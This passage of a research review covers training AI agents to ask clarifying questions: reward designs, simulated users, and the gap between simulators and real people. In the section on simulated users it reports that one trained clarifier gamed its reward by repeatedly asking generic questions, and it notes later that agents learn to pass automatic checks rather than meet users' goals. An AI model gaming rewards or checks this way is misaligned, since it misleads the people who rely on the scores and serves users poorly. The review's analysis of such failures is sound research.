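Missing information caused only a small part of the weakest agents' failures. Qwen3-8B, one of these agents, succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the clarifier and 18.0% when the customer explained everything in the first message.

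Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with this kind of reward as a comparison for CLEAT. The travel score rose from 26.7% to 43.8%, but judgment accuracy on IN3 barely changed (65.7% to 66.7%), and the score on the retail part of a successor to τ-bench fell from 20.9% to 18.0%. Rewarding an agent for learning more about the goal seems to help in some tasks, but it's less reliable than rewarding the effect on the task.

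### Which questions help with software

Scoring a question by its effect on the task takes a lot of computation when each attempt has dozens of steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead measured in advance which information matters and then rewarded questions about it. They removed different kinds of information from reports of software problems and had a coding agent attempt 700 of the incomplete versions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% for the full reports.

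They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. A Shapley value is the average change in predicted success from adding one kind of information, taken over all the orders in which the kinds could be added.

| Information | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Error information, such as a stack trace | 0.183 |
| How to implement the fix | 0.098 |
| Expected behavior | 0.057 |
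| External references | 0.036 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that the information people most often leave out is not the most valuable. In their text, they say expected behavior is left out most often, in 65% of unclear reports, but their table lists that figure for error information. If the table is right, error information is both the most often left out and the most valuable.

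Even a question about valuable information is useless if the user can't answer it. The study calls a question answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. "Share the stack trace" is a typical answerable question, and "What is the middleware execution order?" is a typical unanswerable one. Answerable questions tended to ask for little at a time, and for something the user could see, copy or run. This test is only an approximation, because a real user might be able to run a command and give a result that isn't in the full report, or might have forgotten details that are.

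The reward for training has four equal parts. Questions should not ask for what the report already contains, should not be generic or repetitive, should be answerable, and should concern valuable information. A set of questions that fails an early check gets nothing for the later ones. In a test on 250 incomplete reports, the trained model, CLARITI, did about as well as GPT-5 with fewer questions:

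| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, so its clearer advantage is that it asked fewer questions. But only 37% of its questions were answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's.

Leaving answerability out of the reward cut task success to 24.4%. This drop is hard to explain by answerability alone, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable 34% of the time, yet it solved 29.6% of the tasks.

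### Simulated users who reveal too much

All these methods depend on how the simulated user behaves. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the simulated customer treated any question as an invitation to reveal the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These earned high rewards but didn't work in more complex situations. Deng and colleagues fixed this with a stricter customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all." The final tests went back to the more helpful customer, so they don't show how well the clarifier works with a difficult one.

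CIGAsk's simulated user follows similar rules: it must answer only what the agent asks, in fewer than 20 words, and push back if the question is vague. Following these rules takes a capable model. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a three-billion-parameter model, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. In a check of eight cases, the small model's reply matched what the user meant only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development instead of administrative costs. After a wrong answer like this, the agent gets little or no reward for a good question. A seven-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all eight cases, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

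Other simulators still make things easy for the agent. One prompt in *InfoPO* (2026), another method that rewards information, tells the simulated user to offer more details if the agent seems to be making progress.

An agent can also adapt to the habits of one simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared a simulated user whose replies varied little with one whose replies varied more. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but its performance got worse when other models played the user.

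### Labels and the price of a question

CIGAsk needs someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear, so it still learns when to ask largely from human judgments. These labels suit this purpose better than CoDraw's because they describe the request rather than what one player happened to do. But annotators can disagree about ambiguity too, and most requests outside research datasets have no label. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with an estimate of the model's own uncertainty, which would bring back the calibration problems of uncertainty thresholds.

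CLEAT doesn't need a label for each decision to ask, but on IN3 its training score includes credit for meeting the user's requirements, which also have to be annotated. All the methods need the right answer, the full goal or a way to check the result. These are easier to provide for a coding task with tests than for a request to plan a nice weekend.

Rewards for information also don't account for the user's time. In the method of Deng and colleagues, three questions that each reveal one detail earn the same total reward as one question that reveals all three, because the intermediate terms cancel. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only where the benchmark specifies one. Without a penalty, a question that adds almost nothing still has positive value, so the agent should ask it.

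Asking more questions can also lower the agent's success rate. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at just over 21% with a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell at higher limits. They suspect that the additional text distracts the agent.

DialogGRPO, the training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), maps out many possible conversations before training. It gives each question credit for the details it reveals and for how well the conversation can go from there. It also applies a fixed penalty to each turn, so a question that reveals nothing scores below average. The trained model asked about more than 88% of vague requests, and the paper reports that it did not ask too much about complete ones. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, as with the penalty for asking in the expected-regret formula.

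### Evidence from real people

None of the tests of CIGAsk, CLEAT, the τ-bench clarifier or CLARITI included real users, and a large study of τ-bench suggests that this matters. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

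Simulated customers tended to give more information at once than people did. A simulator might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent trained with such simulators gets little practice at asking for details from people who write short messages.

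Making simulators less cooperative doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator a prompt based on their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators to imitate people, describes a customer who was reluctant to share personal details. The real customer questioned the request and then complied, while the simulator kept refusing and asked for a transfer.

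The results also depend on who the users are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

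Even the score for the task may not match what users want. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and rated a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. People can be wrong, since a customer may not notice that an agent changed the wrong record. But an agent that learns only from the automatic check will learn to pass it, even when that isn't what the user wants.

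UserRL trains agents with simulated users on clarification and other tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that tests with real people confirmed the gains from this training. It adds that UserRL's simulated users are cooperative, while real users are often vague.
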